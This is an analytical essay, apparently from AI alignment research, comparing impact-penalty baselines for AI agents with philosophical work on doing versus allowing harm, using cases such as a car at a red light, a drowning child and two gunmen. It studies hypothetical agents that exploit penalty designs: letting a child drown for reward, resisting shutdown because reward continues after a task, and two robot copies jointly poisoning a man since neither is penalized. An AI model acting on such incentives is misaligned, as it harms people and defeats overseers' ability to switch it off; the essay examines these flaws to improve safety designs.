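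In the initial inaction baseline, the car never moves, so the pedestrian lives. The agent incurs a penalty only if it hits the pedestrian, so it sets off at any β and stops at the light whenever β is above 0.05.

The figure of 20 has to come from the deviation measure. In the comments on the post, a reader objected that a good penalty should treat a dead pedestrian differently from a pigeon that flies up from the road. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, large or small. The deviation measure should then penalize the pedestrian's death more, which relative reachability and attainable utility do because a death removes more options. When pressed on how such a measure would rank people, pigeons and cats, she agreed that impact measures probably need some information about what things mean to people.

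Another reader felt that killing someone by doing nothing was different from doing nothing without killing anyone, and asked whether impact measures accounted for the difference. Krakovna suggested that the feeling came partly from the verb "killing", which implies responsibility, and proposed saying instead that someone dies while the agent does nothing. This rewording suits the case of a stranger who dies while the agent is idle, but not the red-light case, because there the agent set in motion the car that kills the pedestrian.

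### Letting oneself do harm

Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. In the standard case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Poisoner, a woman has put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot this morning. A man drinks from the pot every afternoon and will die unless she warns him. Staying silent would not itself be killing him, but it would allow her earlier act to become a killing.

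The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson (2002) gave an early account of the problem in *Två handling/underlåtelseparadoxer* ("Two act/omission paradoxes"). He imagines that you give a man named Vic a light push to get past him on a narrow ledge. Vic loses his balance and will fall to his death unless you hold out a hand. Persson says that the push alone was not wrong, but that pushing Vic and then withholding your hand would be wrong, because you kill him only if you do both.

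The car example has the same structure. Accelerating harms nobody unless the agent also fails to stop. The initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent only if it does both. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes accelerating as though the agent were certain not to stop, then adds no penalty if it fails to stop.

Persson used the ledge to attack the distinction between doing and allowing. Suppose Vic's falling body would block a landslide that is about to kill five people. Those who accept the distinction would forbid you to kill Vic to save the five but might permit you to let him die. Withholding your hand then seems both permitted, because you let him die, and forbidden, because you let your own push kill him.

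Persson considers two solutions and finds both unsatisfactory. A "present-self-focus" gives primary importance to what you do now, but it needs a reason why the present should matter so much. A "self-other divide" contrasts harm that comes from your own agency, at whatever time, with harm that comes from elsewhere. Persson says this divide has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" (quoted in Woollard's review of his 2013 book), because it requires people to care more about their own wrongs than about equally serious wrongs by others.

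The stepwise baseline corresponds to the present-self-focus, because the agent answers only for its latest action. The initial inaction baseline corresponds to the self-other divide, because the agent goes on answering for everything it has started and never answers for harm that would have happened without it. Persson's complaints carry over to the machines:

- To a stepwise agent, a pedestrian in front of its own moving car is no different from one in front of somebody else's.
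- An agent with the initial inaction baseline would catch Vic and let the landslide kill the five, because their deaths are already in the baseline. If somebody else had pushed Vic, it would pay nothing for letting him fall either.

The correspondence fails for harm that comes from the agent's own body. In Persson's example, a man feels a spasm beginning in his finger that will pull a trigger and kill Vic unless he suppresses it. In the 2002 paper, the present-self-focus and the self-other divide both forbid him to let the spasm run its course. Similarly, a robot's faulty motor might be about to swing its arm into a passer-by. If the arm would have swung the same way had the robot done nothing since it was switched on, both inaction baselines include the injury, and the robot receives no penalty for failing to hold its arm still, which few designers would accept. Woollard thinks people owe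 more than usual to anyone whom their body or past behaviour has endangered.

### Stronger than aid, weaker than not harming

Jason Hanna tested the moral status of these cases by comparing them with simpler ones. Suppose the poisoner has time either to warn her one victim or to save five strangers from drowning. If staying silent would merely allow harm, she ought to save the five, but intuitively she must warn her victim. Suppose instead that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by running over an unconscious stranger lying in the road. If staying silent would be as bad as killing, she ought to run over the stranger, since one death is better than five, but intuitively she must not. The duty to stop harm one has set in motion therefore seems stronger than the duty to aid and weaker than the duty not to harm.

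We can test the two baselines on the same cases. Suppose an agent has poisoned the tea and receives a penalty of β for each person who is dead but would be alive in the baseline, with no credit for lives saved.

| Choice | Hanna's verdict | Stepwise baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn one victim, or save five strangers | Warn the victim | Warn: 0. Save the strangers: 0 | Warn: 0. Save the strangers: β |
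| Run over a stranger to warn five victims, or stay put | Stay put | Run over: β. Stay: 0 | Run over: β. Stay: 5β |

Each baseline passes one test and fails the other. The stepwise agent has no more reason to help its own victim than to help a stranger. An agent with the initial inaction baseline treats its past victims the same as someone it is about to run over, so it kills one person to reduce its total number of victims.

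Even in the test it passes, the initial baseline gives too much weight to preventing harm the agent has set in motion. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* (2021) describes a poisoner who is unsure whether the white powder she put in some tea was arsenic or sugar. She can either pour the tea away or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks that, intuitively, the poisoner may pour the tea away even if she is only 75% sure it contains poison. An agent that minimizes its expected penalty would do so even if the chance were 1%, because the strangers' deaths add nothing to its penalty.

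Another of Hanna's cases favours neither side so clearly. Last week you started a process that was about to kill five people. Five minutes ago you pressed a button that will save them but kill one other person. A second button would cancel the effects of the first. Hanna thinks that anyone who forbids pressing the first button must require pressing the second, because it would be strange to forbid starting the process that kills the one person but permit letting it continue. The stepwise baseline gives this pair of verdicts. It penalises the agent by β for pressing the first button. By the next step the five are safe in the baseline, so pressing the second button would incur a penalty of 5β. Unruh points out that the pair can be defended, because the five are no longer in danger after the first press, and putting them back in danger would be a new wrong.

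Several philosophers have tried to justify the middle status. Woollard argues that people are not normally permitted to kill to avoid letting themselves kill, because what they do now reflects their present deliberation in a way their past acts cannot. But she also thinks that a duty to rescue someone from a threat you created does not put your body at that person's disposal the way a duty to rescue strangers would. Unruh argues that we have a special obligation to people we have wronged, which puts them ahead of strangers but does not permit killing for their sake. Hanna had rejected this idea because it does not seem to cover a violent sleepwalker, who ought to buy expensive medicine before she has wronged anyone. Unruh replies that the obligation extends to people we can foresee wronging, which is why someone prone to drunk driving should order a cab before going out.

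A designer could try to build the middle status by adding the two penalties together. Suppose a death incurs a penalty of β against the initial inaction baseline, and a further 10β if the agent's latest action brings it about. The penalty is then 11β for running over the stranger and 5β for staying put, so the agent stays put. It also still warns its own victim rather than saving the five strangers. But it would run over the stranger if there were twelve people to warn. The trouble at the red light also returns, because the agent would incur a penalty of 200β on accelerating, even if it meant to stop, and at no value of β would it both set off and stop. Reducing the extra penalty from 10β to 5β makes the agent a careful driver when β is between 0.05 and 0.09, but it then runs over the stranger for the sake of seven victims.

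### Paying to lose a choice

Armstrong argues in *Dynamic inconsistency of the stepwise inaction baseline* that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. An agent with ordinary rewards and nobody to bargain with should never need to do this, since it can make the right choice when the time comes.

Suppose somebody offers the agent a device that stops the car at every red light, whatever the agent does. With the device, the forecast made when the agent accelerates contains no accident, so the trip scores 9. Without it, the agent can make the same trip by using the brake, but this scores 9 − 20β. If β is 0.2, the agent's best option without the device is to drive through the light for a score of 6, so it would give up as many as 3 points to have the device. If β is 1, its best option without the device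 is to stay parked for a score of 0, so it would give up as many as 9.

The purchase is welcome here because a pedestrian survives, but the penalty measures the trip badly. Whether the device or the agent applies the brake, the car stops at the same place and the pedestrian crosses unhurt, yet the penalty differs by 20β. Under the initial inaction baseline, stopping at the light scores 9 with or without the device, so an agent with a β above 0.05 would not buy the device.

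Despite this inconsistency, a stepwise agent with a fixed set of choices keeps to its plan, though it would give something up to have a different set. Krakovna counts it as an advantage of the stepwise baseline that the program can compute it from the previous state alone, without knowing how the agent got there. This is called the Markov property, and standard reinforcement learning relies on it.

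The initial inaction baseline lacks this property because it depends on how many steps have passed. Krakovna suggests either drawing one baseline state at random from the forecast of inaction, or penalizing the agent once at the start by comparing a forecast of its own policy with a forecast of inaction. The single penalty would account for the agent's later braking, but it requires a complete model of the environment, whereas a forecast of inaction requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

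### Rewarding the finished task

Krakovna's own solution to the door and red light cases was to return to the initial inaction baseline, which encourages offsetting. To protect task effects, as in the Vase room, she would reward the agent in every state where the task remains done.

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it tolerate damage. Suppose a machine earns reward for every hour a room stays warm, and the heat is warping a piano. If the hourly reward exceeds the charges for the warmth and the piano together, the machine keeps heating.
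- Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that delivers parcels all day earns its reward bit by bit, and there is no single condition for the designer to reward.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has finished loses reward if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this. If it earns 1 per step and has 100 steps left, being switched off costs it 100.

The piano objection is a matter of degree, since any task reward can outweigh a penalty if β is too low. The shutdown objection is more serious, because the remedy creates a danger that was absent when the agent received a single reward and had nothing more to gain.

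### Resetting the baseline

For tasks where such a reward is impractical, Krakovna proposed resetting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The program then works out what would follow if the agent did nothing from the rewarded state onward. A reader called Flo, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, first described the baseline as the last rewarded state itself. Krakovna replied that this would be a starting-state baseline, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Her proposal requires a sparse reward, which the agent receives only for real achievements and not for small steps along the way. The program also needs inaction rollouts at each reset and at the end, to catch delayed harm.

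This hybrid works on the conveyor belt. Once the agent has its reward, the vase is safe in the new baseline, so putting it back on the belt adds to the penalty. The hybrid also works at the red light, because the agent earns nothing until it reaches the end of the road, and until then the car stays parked in the baseline.

The reset fails when the cleanup comes after the reward. Suppose a robot shuts off the water to a house to fix a tap, and earns its reward when the tap is fixed. The rollout at that moment predicts a house without water, so the robot incurs a penalty. The new baseline then starts with the water off, so the robot gains nothing by turning it back on. This is the same problem as in the red light example, except that the baseline resets after the whole repair instead of after a single step. The designer could withhold the reward until the water is running, but would have to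 anticipate this problem. The reset also doesn't help with the parcel deliveries, where rewards arrive continually.

A reader of Krakovna's post suggested comparing the outcomes of braking and of driving on with the current state of the world. The pedestrian is alive now, so killing them should count as a bigger change than stopping the car. The reader was less sure about the door. Another commenter liked the idea but warned that it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being switched off, since being switched off would also be a large change from the present.

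### Tracing what the task causes

Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was an unsolved problem and that the field needed a new baseline that allows desirable offsetting and prevents undesirable offsetting. They sketched how this might work for tasks with a definite goal state. The designer would find the goal state in a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. Anything the goal state directly causes counts as a consequence of the task, so the agent may not interfere with it, but the agent may offset anything else.

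In theory, this sorts the three cases correctly. The vase stays whole because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent may not break it. The door was open before the agent reached the store, and reaching the store did not cause that, so the agent may close it. Arriving at the end of the road does not cause the agent to hit the pedestrian, so the agent may brake.

The proposal needs a causal graph of everything the agent might affect, and Lindner and colleagues left open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state. It would also forbid the agent from undoing some consequences that nobody wants. Suppose a robot builds a garden wall that sends rainwater into a neighbour's cellar. The flood follows from the goal state just as directly as the privacy the owner wanted, so the robot is not allowed to drain the cellar. To tell the two apart, the program would need information about why the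 owner asked for a wall.

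## A drowning child: whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it

An agent that leaves a door open or fails to brake has at least helped to start the harm that follows. When the agent had no part in starting a harm, neither inaction baseline penalizes it for standing by. The American philosopher James Rachels (1975) gave the best-known argument against excusing people in this way. His *Active and Passive Euthanasia* attacked the American Medical Association's policy, which allowed doctors to stop treating a dying patient but forbade them to kill one out of mercy. He thought many people accepted this policy because they believed killing is in itself worse than letting die, and he tested that belief by comparing two imaginary men.

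In a thought experiment by Rachels, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but as he enters the bathroom his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is ready to push the boy's head back under, but he does not need to, and he watches him drown. Rachels wrote that it would be "no defense at all" for Jones to plead that he had only let the boy die.

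### Two runs of one agent

Smith and Jones differ only in what they found in the bathroom, so the same program could represent both. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10, representing the inheritance, if the boy is dead by the end of the evening. It receives a penalty of β if his fate differs from the baseline, although a loss-only measure does not penalize a rescue. The boy is sitting up in the bath in Smith's run, while in Jones's he slips soon after the robot starts.

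| What the robot does | Starting-state baseline | Either inaction baseline, loss-only | Either inaction baseline, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's run: pushes the boy under | 10 − β | 10 − β | 10 − β |
| Smith's run: leaves him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jones's run: watches him drown | 10 − β | 10 | 10 |
| Jones's run: lifts him out | 0 | 0 | −β |

With an inaction baseline and β below 10, the robot behaves as Rachels's villains do. It pushes the child under if the child would otherwise survive, and watches if the child is already drowning. With β above 10 it never pushes, but it still gets its reward of 10 whenever a child drowns without its help. As with the asteroid, no value of β makes it rescue the child.

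Only the starting-state baseline treats the two runs alike. With β above 10, the robot leaves the boy alone in Smith's run and saves him in Jones's. Rachels would presumably approve, but the same baseline also led an agent to take a diner's sushi off the conveyor belt.

### The bare-difference argument

Philosophers call Rachels's reasoning the bare-difference argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

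1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's conduct is morally no worse than Jones's.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, it would be worse in any pair of cases that differed in this respect alone.
4. Therefore killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

*Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (Perrett, 1996) defended an argument of this form. Rachels did not deny that most actual killings are worse than most actual cases of letting die, but he attributed this to other factors, such as the murderer's greed and the doctor's compassion. He noted that newspapers are full of murders, while people rarely hear of anyone letting another person die, except doctors acting humanely. So people learn to think worse of killing, a habit related to what psychologists call omission bias.

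If Rachels is right, the robot is penalized β in one run and nothing in the other because of a difference that does not matter in itself. The designer could still keep the penalty as a rule of thumb. A machine's unplanned changes usually do damage, and inaction usually does none because people rarely need rescuing. But this defense gives no reason to exempt inaction when the robot can see a child face down in the water.

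### Whether the cases are equal

Scott Hill rejects the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2018 objection is that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, but Smith did not have the option of merely letting him die. Hill adds a man who, like Jones, finds his cousin already drowning, but chooses to kill him instead of letting him drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

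This reply does not help the designer. A robot that holds a drowning boy underwater incurs no penalty with either inaction baseline, since he would have drowned anyway. Holding him underwater and watching him drown both score 10. Hill's best evidence that killing is worse is therefore a case in which killing incurs no penalty.

The tie resembles an example that another philosopher, Kopeikin, used against Hill. A man finds his cousin drowning and does not care whether he kills the boy or lets him die. He flips a coin, and will hold the boy underwater if it lands heads and watch him drown if it lands tails. Kopeikin finds the two outcomes morally equal. A robot whose options have tied scores is in the same position, with the program's tie-breaking rule in place of the coin.

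In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill replies that the coin distorts our judgment by drawing attention to luck. Suppose two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement in the same way and one of them kills a family. His act seems worse until someone points out that only luck separates the two drivers. If luck makes different acts look alike, the coin cases would seem equal whether or not killing is worse, so they cannot settle whether it is. Hill is also unpersuaded by Rachels's point about newspapers, since editors may give murders more space because readers already think them worse.

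Kopeikin had also worried that Hill's original example was more violent than its counterpart, so Hill supplied a gentler one. Jones is about to gas his cousin when he notices that a leak will kill the boy anyway. He patches the leak and then releases his own gas. The two inaction baselines give different results here. Under the stepwise baseline, a robot that did this would receive a penalty of β for releasing the gas, because by then the boy was safe. Under the initial inaction baseline it would receive no penalty, because the leak would have killed him if the robot had been idle all evening. The stepwise baseline thus matches Hill's judgment about the gas but not about the bath, only because the boy was briefly out of danger after the leak was patched, which hardly seems enough to justify the difference.

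### What each man may have to give up

Frances Kamm questions the second premise. She asks us to suppose that killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life. She thinks killing him would be permissible if he were Smith but not if he were Jones. If she is right, people do see a moral difference between the two men, though they don't express it when asked only how badly each behaved. Some readers may find her judgment less certain than the one it is meant to correct.

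Few people would object to dismantling either robot to save a child, so the test needs a different form for machines. We can ask how much reward the robot would give up to revive the boy, leaving the inheritance aside:

- Under the initial inaction baseline with a loss-only measure, the robot that pushed him would give up as much as β, because reviving him removes its penalty. The robot that watched would give up nothing.
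- Under the stepwise baseline, neither robot would give up anything, because the boy's death is part of the baseline by the next step.

The initial inaction baseline therefore produces a difference like Kamm's, but more extreme. She claims only that Jones need not lose his life, and she could still expect him to try to resuscitate the boy.

### Blame and justification

Warren Quinn accepts that Smith and Jones may be equally bad. He thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) defends a version of the distinction based on rights. He compares it to the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override this right more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.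 Similarly, killing can take more to justify than letting die, even though an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally wicked. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so we can't learn from comparing them how much each would have needed.

This fits the penalty rather well, because β also sets a threshold, the gain at which the robot becomes willing to push. But the threshold for watching is zero. Quinn holds that the right to be saved is weaker than the right not to be killed, but he does not hold that any gain at all can outweigh it.

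*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the companion to Woollard's earlier survey, gives an example in which the difference seems clear. You work for a mountain rescue service and are driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital, where they will die unless they arrive soon. A boulder is rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. You are allowed to drive on, even though stopping would save him. But if the boulder were instead blocking your road, you would not be allowed to push it down the slope onto Charlie to get through.

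A designer could follow Quinn by using two penalties. Suppose the penalty is 30 for a death that the robot brings about and 12 for one that it could have prevented, and that delivering the two patients earns a reward of 20, with no separate penalty if they die.

| Choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Smith's run: push the boy under | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Jones's run: watch the boy drown | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Drive past Charlie | 20 − 12 = 8 |
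| Push the boulder onto Charlie | 20 − 30 = −10 |

Sparing the boy, stopping for Charlie and waiting behind the boulder all score 0. The robot therefore neither drowns the boy nor lets him drown, and it drives past Charlie but will not crush him. A designer can condemn both Smith and Jones while still making killing harder to justify than letting die. However, neither inaction baseline produces the penalty of 12. To keep the robot from taking people's lunches again, the designer would have to specify which events count as harms worth preventing.

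### Kagan's objection to adding up

The same method leads to opposite conclusions in the bath and mountain road cases. If a pair of cases with no moral difference proves that the distinction never matters in itself, a pair with a clear difference should prove that it does. Shelly Kagan concluded that the method is faulty because it depends on the third premise. He traced that premise to an "additive assumption" that each factor contributes a fixed amount to an act's moral status and that these amounts add up to the total. He asked why we should add them rather than, say, multiply them. A factor might matter a great deal in one setting and not at all in another. Kamm makes a similar claim in her principle of contextual interaction.

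The idea is familiar from other kinds of value. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but much less useful apart. Smith and Jones's greed may also be so repellent that we would not notice a small difference between killing and letting die. Richard Trammell compared the problem to tasting two wines after mixing both with green persimmon juice.

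Kagan's reply defends the moral distinction but not the usual penalty. The robot's total is *r* − β*d*, so the same change in the world always subtracts the same amount, whatever the robot's reasons and however easily it could have helped. A designer who uses this formula is therefore making the additive assumption. This makes the bath a fair test of a flat penalty, even if it is a poor test of the moral distinction. If pushing and watching deserve the same penalty in even one pair of cases, a formula that always separates them by β is wrong about that pair.

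The penalty could instead depend on context. Suppose pushing always carries a penalty of β, while watching carries β when a rescue would be easy and less as the rescue requires more sacrifice, falling to zero when other people would die as a result. Pushing the boy under and watching him drown would then carry the same penalty. Driving past Charlie would carry none, but pushing the boulder onto him would still carry β. The program would have to estimate the sacrifice required by every possible rescue. It would also have to ignore the inheritance, or Jones could claim that saving the boy required a large sacrifice because he would lose a fortune.

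### Two drugs with the same survival rate

The distinction also seems to matter when nobody is greedy and the outcomes are equally good. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A cautious drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer the cautious one because it never kills a patient who would have recovered.

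It helps to divide 100 patients by what would have happened to them without treatment, assuming that the drastic drug is equally likely to kill patients in both groups:

| Patients | Deaths untreated | Deaths with the cautious drug | Deaths with the drastic drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who would have recovered | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 who would have died | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| All 100 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Switching from the cautious drug to the drastic one saves ten more of the patients whom the disease would have killed, and kills ten who would have recovered. A doctor who cares only about the number of survivors has no reason to prefer either drug.

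Richens and colleagues define counterfactual harm so that an algorithm can tell them apart. Suppose an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, with outcome *y*, and that *ā* is a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

Here *P*(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) is the probability that the outcome would have been *y*′ under the default action, given what actually happened. *U* is how good the result is for the person affected, and the sum runs over every possible *y*′. Like a loss-only measure, the formula counts only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the chance that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. That chance is 0 for the cautious drug and 0.1 for the drastic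 one.

Counterfactual benefit is the same formula with the two values of *U* swapped. It is 0.3 for the cautious drug and 0.4 for the drastic one. Richens and colleagues proved that benefit minus harm always equals the improvement over the default, which here is 0.3 for both drugs. To make an agent averse to harm, they replace its utility with a harm-penalized utility:

*V*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) − λ · *h*(*a*, *x*, *y*)

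The weight λ plays the same role as β. With λ at 1, the cautious drug scores 0.8 and the drastic one 0.7, and the cautious drug scores higher at any λ above zero. An agent with λ at 1 will also accept a lower survival rate to avoid harm. If an improved version of the drastic drug cured 85% of patients and killed 15%, the expected harm would be 0.075 and the score would be 0.85 − 0.075λ. The agent would still choose the cautious drug, even though five more patients in every hundred would die.

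An ordinary impact penalty distinguishes between the drugs only if the program compares outcomes patient by patient. Measured against the average survival of untreated patients, neither drug causes any loss, since both raise survival from 50% to 80%. To find the ten patients who would have recovered, the program needs a causal model of the disease and the drug, because survival statistics alone do not identify them. An absolute measure applied patient by patient also favors the cautious drug, but it penalizes the 30 lives that this drug saves, so with β above 1 the agent would prefer to treat nobody.

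The drug example is better evidence for the asymmetry than Smith and Jones is against it, because the doctor has no malice to affect our judgment. Hill gives another example without malice. In one case, you spend $3,400 over four years on things like video games and books for your children, when the money could have saved a child's life. In the other, you get the same things by pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Most people do the equivalent of the first and would be horrified by the second. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline matches these judgments, since it is zero for the spending and β for pressing the buttons.

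The definition does not settle Rachels's dispute, however, because the designer has to choose the default and the verdict depends on that choice. If the default is to do nothing, Smith causes harm and Jones does not, but if it is to do what a decent relative would do, Jones causes just as much harm as Smith.

### "I had nothing to do with it"

In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post about baselines, a reader asked whether an impact measure should assign a value to the baseline itself. The reader observed that the baseline is sometimes what ought to happen and sometimes what ought not to, as when the car runs down the pedestrian. On this view, an agent should be penalized for disturbing a good baseline but should act differently when the baseline is bad. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. To specify what should happen, a designer would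 usually need human judgments about each environment, and researchers generally want impact measures to work without them.

In the same exchange, she argued that an agent is not responsible for deaths that happen while it is not deployed. By that reasoning, the idle robot in Jones's run is not responsible for the boy's death. If nobody had installed the robot, the boy would have drowned in the same way, and the robot would not have been responsible.

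Jonathan Bennett's objection to this kind of inference applies to the last step. Bennett wrote that only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem significantly like "I had nothing to do with it". We excuse an absent person because we can't infer anything from the death about how that person behaved, whereas a bystander chooses not to help, and the death is a consequence of that choice.

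His objection defeats the claim about responsibility but not the claim about impact. Krakovna could define impact as a departure from what would have happened without the agent. The boy's death in Jones's run would then not be part of the robot's impact, but this would no longer show that the robot had behaved acceptably. The designer would have to account for the drowning somewhere else, presumably in the task reward. But designers turned to impact penalties because they cannot anticipate everything a task reward should include.

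Kamm has a better reason for caring about what would have happened without the agent. Someone who is left to die loses only life he would have had with the other person's help, whereas Smith's victim lost a life that did not depend on Smith. Kamm thinks people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of someone's current efforts than to what that person could give them. On this view, an inaction baseline roughly describes what people have independently of the machine, and the penalty protects those things. This gives the designer a reason to penalize causing harm more than allowing it, but not a reason to leave allowing it unpenalized.

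### Which defences apply to machines

Philosophers designed most defences of the distinction between doing and allowing harm for human agents. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard groups these defences by whether they depend on features of the victim, the agent, or both. When a driverless car does the harm, the victim is usually human but the agent is not.

Samuel Scheffler's defence depends on the agent accepting moral requirements. He argues that anyone who accepts a moral requirement sees himself as responsible for regulating his own conduct. Regulating conduct is something one does, not something one allows, so he already gives special importance to what he does. A robot with an impact penalty need not accept any requirement, since the designer chose β and training produced the robot's behaviour. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whom Woollard discusses, argue that autonomous machines lack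 the consciousness that acting for a reason requires. They think such machines are more like natural disasters than people, and conclude that things would go best if the machines simply produced the best outcomes. Christian List thinks that engineers could build driverless cars that make moral judgments and are responsible for them. Scheffler's defence would cover a machine like that, but probably not the robot by the bath.

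Woollard's earlier defence of the distinction, *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* (2010), argues that nobody can consider every foreseeable harm before acting, any more than one can list every common English word whose fourth letter is "w". Morality can only require people to notice the harms that are easy to notice, and harms they would do are more often easy to notice than harms they would merely allow. A computer has different limits from a person, so the argument does not transfer directly, but a similar one applies to computing the penalty. To find every harm the agent could have prevented, the program would have to examine everything else the agent might have done, whereas finding out what an action changes only requires comparing it with a single alternative, the null action.

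The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's 2020 argument that a machine can violate a person's moral status just as a human agent can. Defences of the distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore apply to machines too when they rest on the victim's status. Those that rest on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences.

Quinn's reason is that if others could rightly kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community and not to him. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this does not explain why the constraint should be on doing harm, since giving special protection to the upper half of the body would also give people some say over themselves. Woollard (2013) tries to fill this gap in *If This Is My Body*. She argues that something belongs to me only if I am protected both from other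 people's actions damaging it against my will and from having to put it at the service of their needs. A constraint against doing harm gives the first protection, and a permission to allow harm gives the second. So a man dying of a snakebite who is driving to hospital may pass someone in the path of a boulder, but may not push a boulder onto someone to clear his way.

This account supports only half of the inaction baseline when applied to the robot. The boy's body belongs to him whether a man or a robot pushes him under, so the reason for imposing the penalty β remains. But the permission to stand by exists to protect what belongs to the agent, and the robot owns neither its body nor its time. Its owner does have a claim, since a robot that had to serve every stranger in need would hardly be the owner's. Even for people, though, the permission has limits, and lifting a child out of a bath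 would take almost nothing from the owner.

It is less clear whether a machine can violate the constraint at all. Woollard points out that rain and lightning do not infringe anyone's rights when they hurt people, and that driverless cars are not quite like either the weather or people. We already treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver. If the car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, the driver counts as doing harm even without moving. Society could adopt a similar convention for driverless cars, by attributing their behaviour to some person or by treating the cars themselves as agents. Woollard thinks these conventions are unsettled, but she rejects the simple answer that the constraint against doing harm does not apply to driverless cars.

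*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not important, in the right way, to the people who stand to be harmed. The case for the asymmetry in machines is more exposed to this objection if it rests on the victim. A patient with the disease has an 80% chance of surviving with either drug. If she cares only about surviving, she has no reason to mind whether her doctor chooses the drug that sometimes kills or the one that sometimes fails to cure. Woollard's account gives her a different reason to mind, because her body is hers and others need her permission before they risk destroying it. The doctor could then ask her which drug she wants. If she chose the one that sometimes kills, a fixed λ would still count that risk against the drug, even though she had agreed to take it.

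## Two killers and one victim: harm that would have happened anyway

With an inaction baseline, an impact penalty counts a patient's death if a drug kills her when she would otherwise have recovered, but not if somebody else was about to kill her. Philosophers call the second kind of harm overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even if this agent had not caused it. Frances Howard-Snyder (2002) devised two such cases as objections to theories that define doing harm by what would have happened otherwise.

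### Franz and Sassan

In one case reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death, which is standard practice in the Gestapo. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way and at the same time. A test that compares what happened with what would have happened in Franz's absence therefore classes him as merely allowing the death. Howard-Snyder thinks it obvious that Franz killed the victim, and that Hans's readiness to step in does not lessen the wrong.

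In the other case, an assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second gunman, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and knows he could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Howard-Snyder used this case against Jonathan Bennett, who held that an agent's connection to a harm is positive, roughly a matter of doing, only if most of the ways the agent could have behaved would have avoided it. Victor would have died under most of the ways Sassan could have behaved, so Bennett's account seems to imply that Sassan only let him die.

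A robot in Sassan's place would receive a penalty of β for each person whose survival differs from the baseline. If it shot at Baxter, he would die.

| What the robot does | Starting-state baseline | Either inaction baseline, loss-only | Either inaction baseline, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots Victor | β | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing, so Baxter shoots Victor | β | 0 | 0 |
| Shoots Baxter | β | β | 2β |

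With the initial inaction baseline, the robot stands idle all day and Baxter kills Victor. With the stepwise baseline, the inaction rollout begins just before the robot pulls the trigger, and Baxter again kills Victor. At any β, the robot therefore receives no penalty for killing Victor and is penalized only if it saves him. The starting-state baseline does count Victor's death, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer any of the three options.

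### Two robots and one glass

The result is worse when the other killer is also a machine with an impact penalty. Suppose robots A and B can each earn 10 by poisoning a man's glass, and either dose is fatal. Each has a loss-only penalty with β = 100. In each robot's baseline, that robot does nothing and the other's conduct is unchanged.

| | B poisons | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A poisons | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −90, B: 0 |
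| A abstains | A: 0, B: −90 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If both robots poison the glass, neither incurs a penalty, because the man would have died from the other dose. Each robot does best by doing what the other does, and both score higher if both poison than if both abstain. Raising β does not change this, but it means each robot must be more certain that the other will poison. A gains by poisoning only if the probability that B will do so is above 1 − 10/β, which is 90% here and 99% when β is 1,000. Two copies of the same program might easily be that certain about each other.

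The designer could instead use a baseline in which both robots are idle. The man survives in that baseline, so his death counts toward the penalty. But if each robot is penalized the full 100 for any departure from this joint baseline, A is also penalized when B acts alone. A then scores −100 if it abstains and −90 if it joins in, so it joins in. To avoid this, the penalty has to depend on what each robot contributed.

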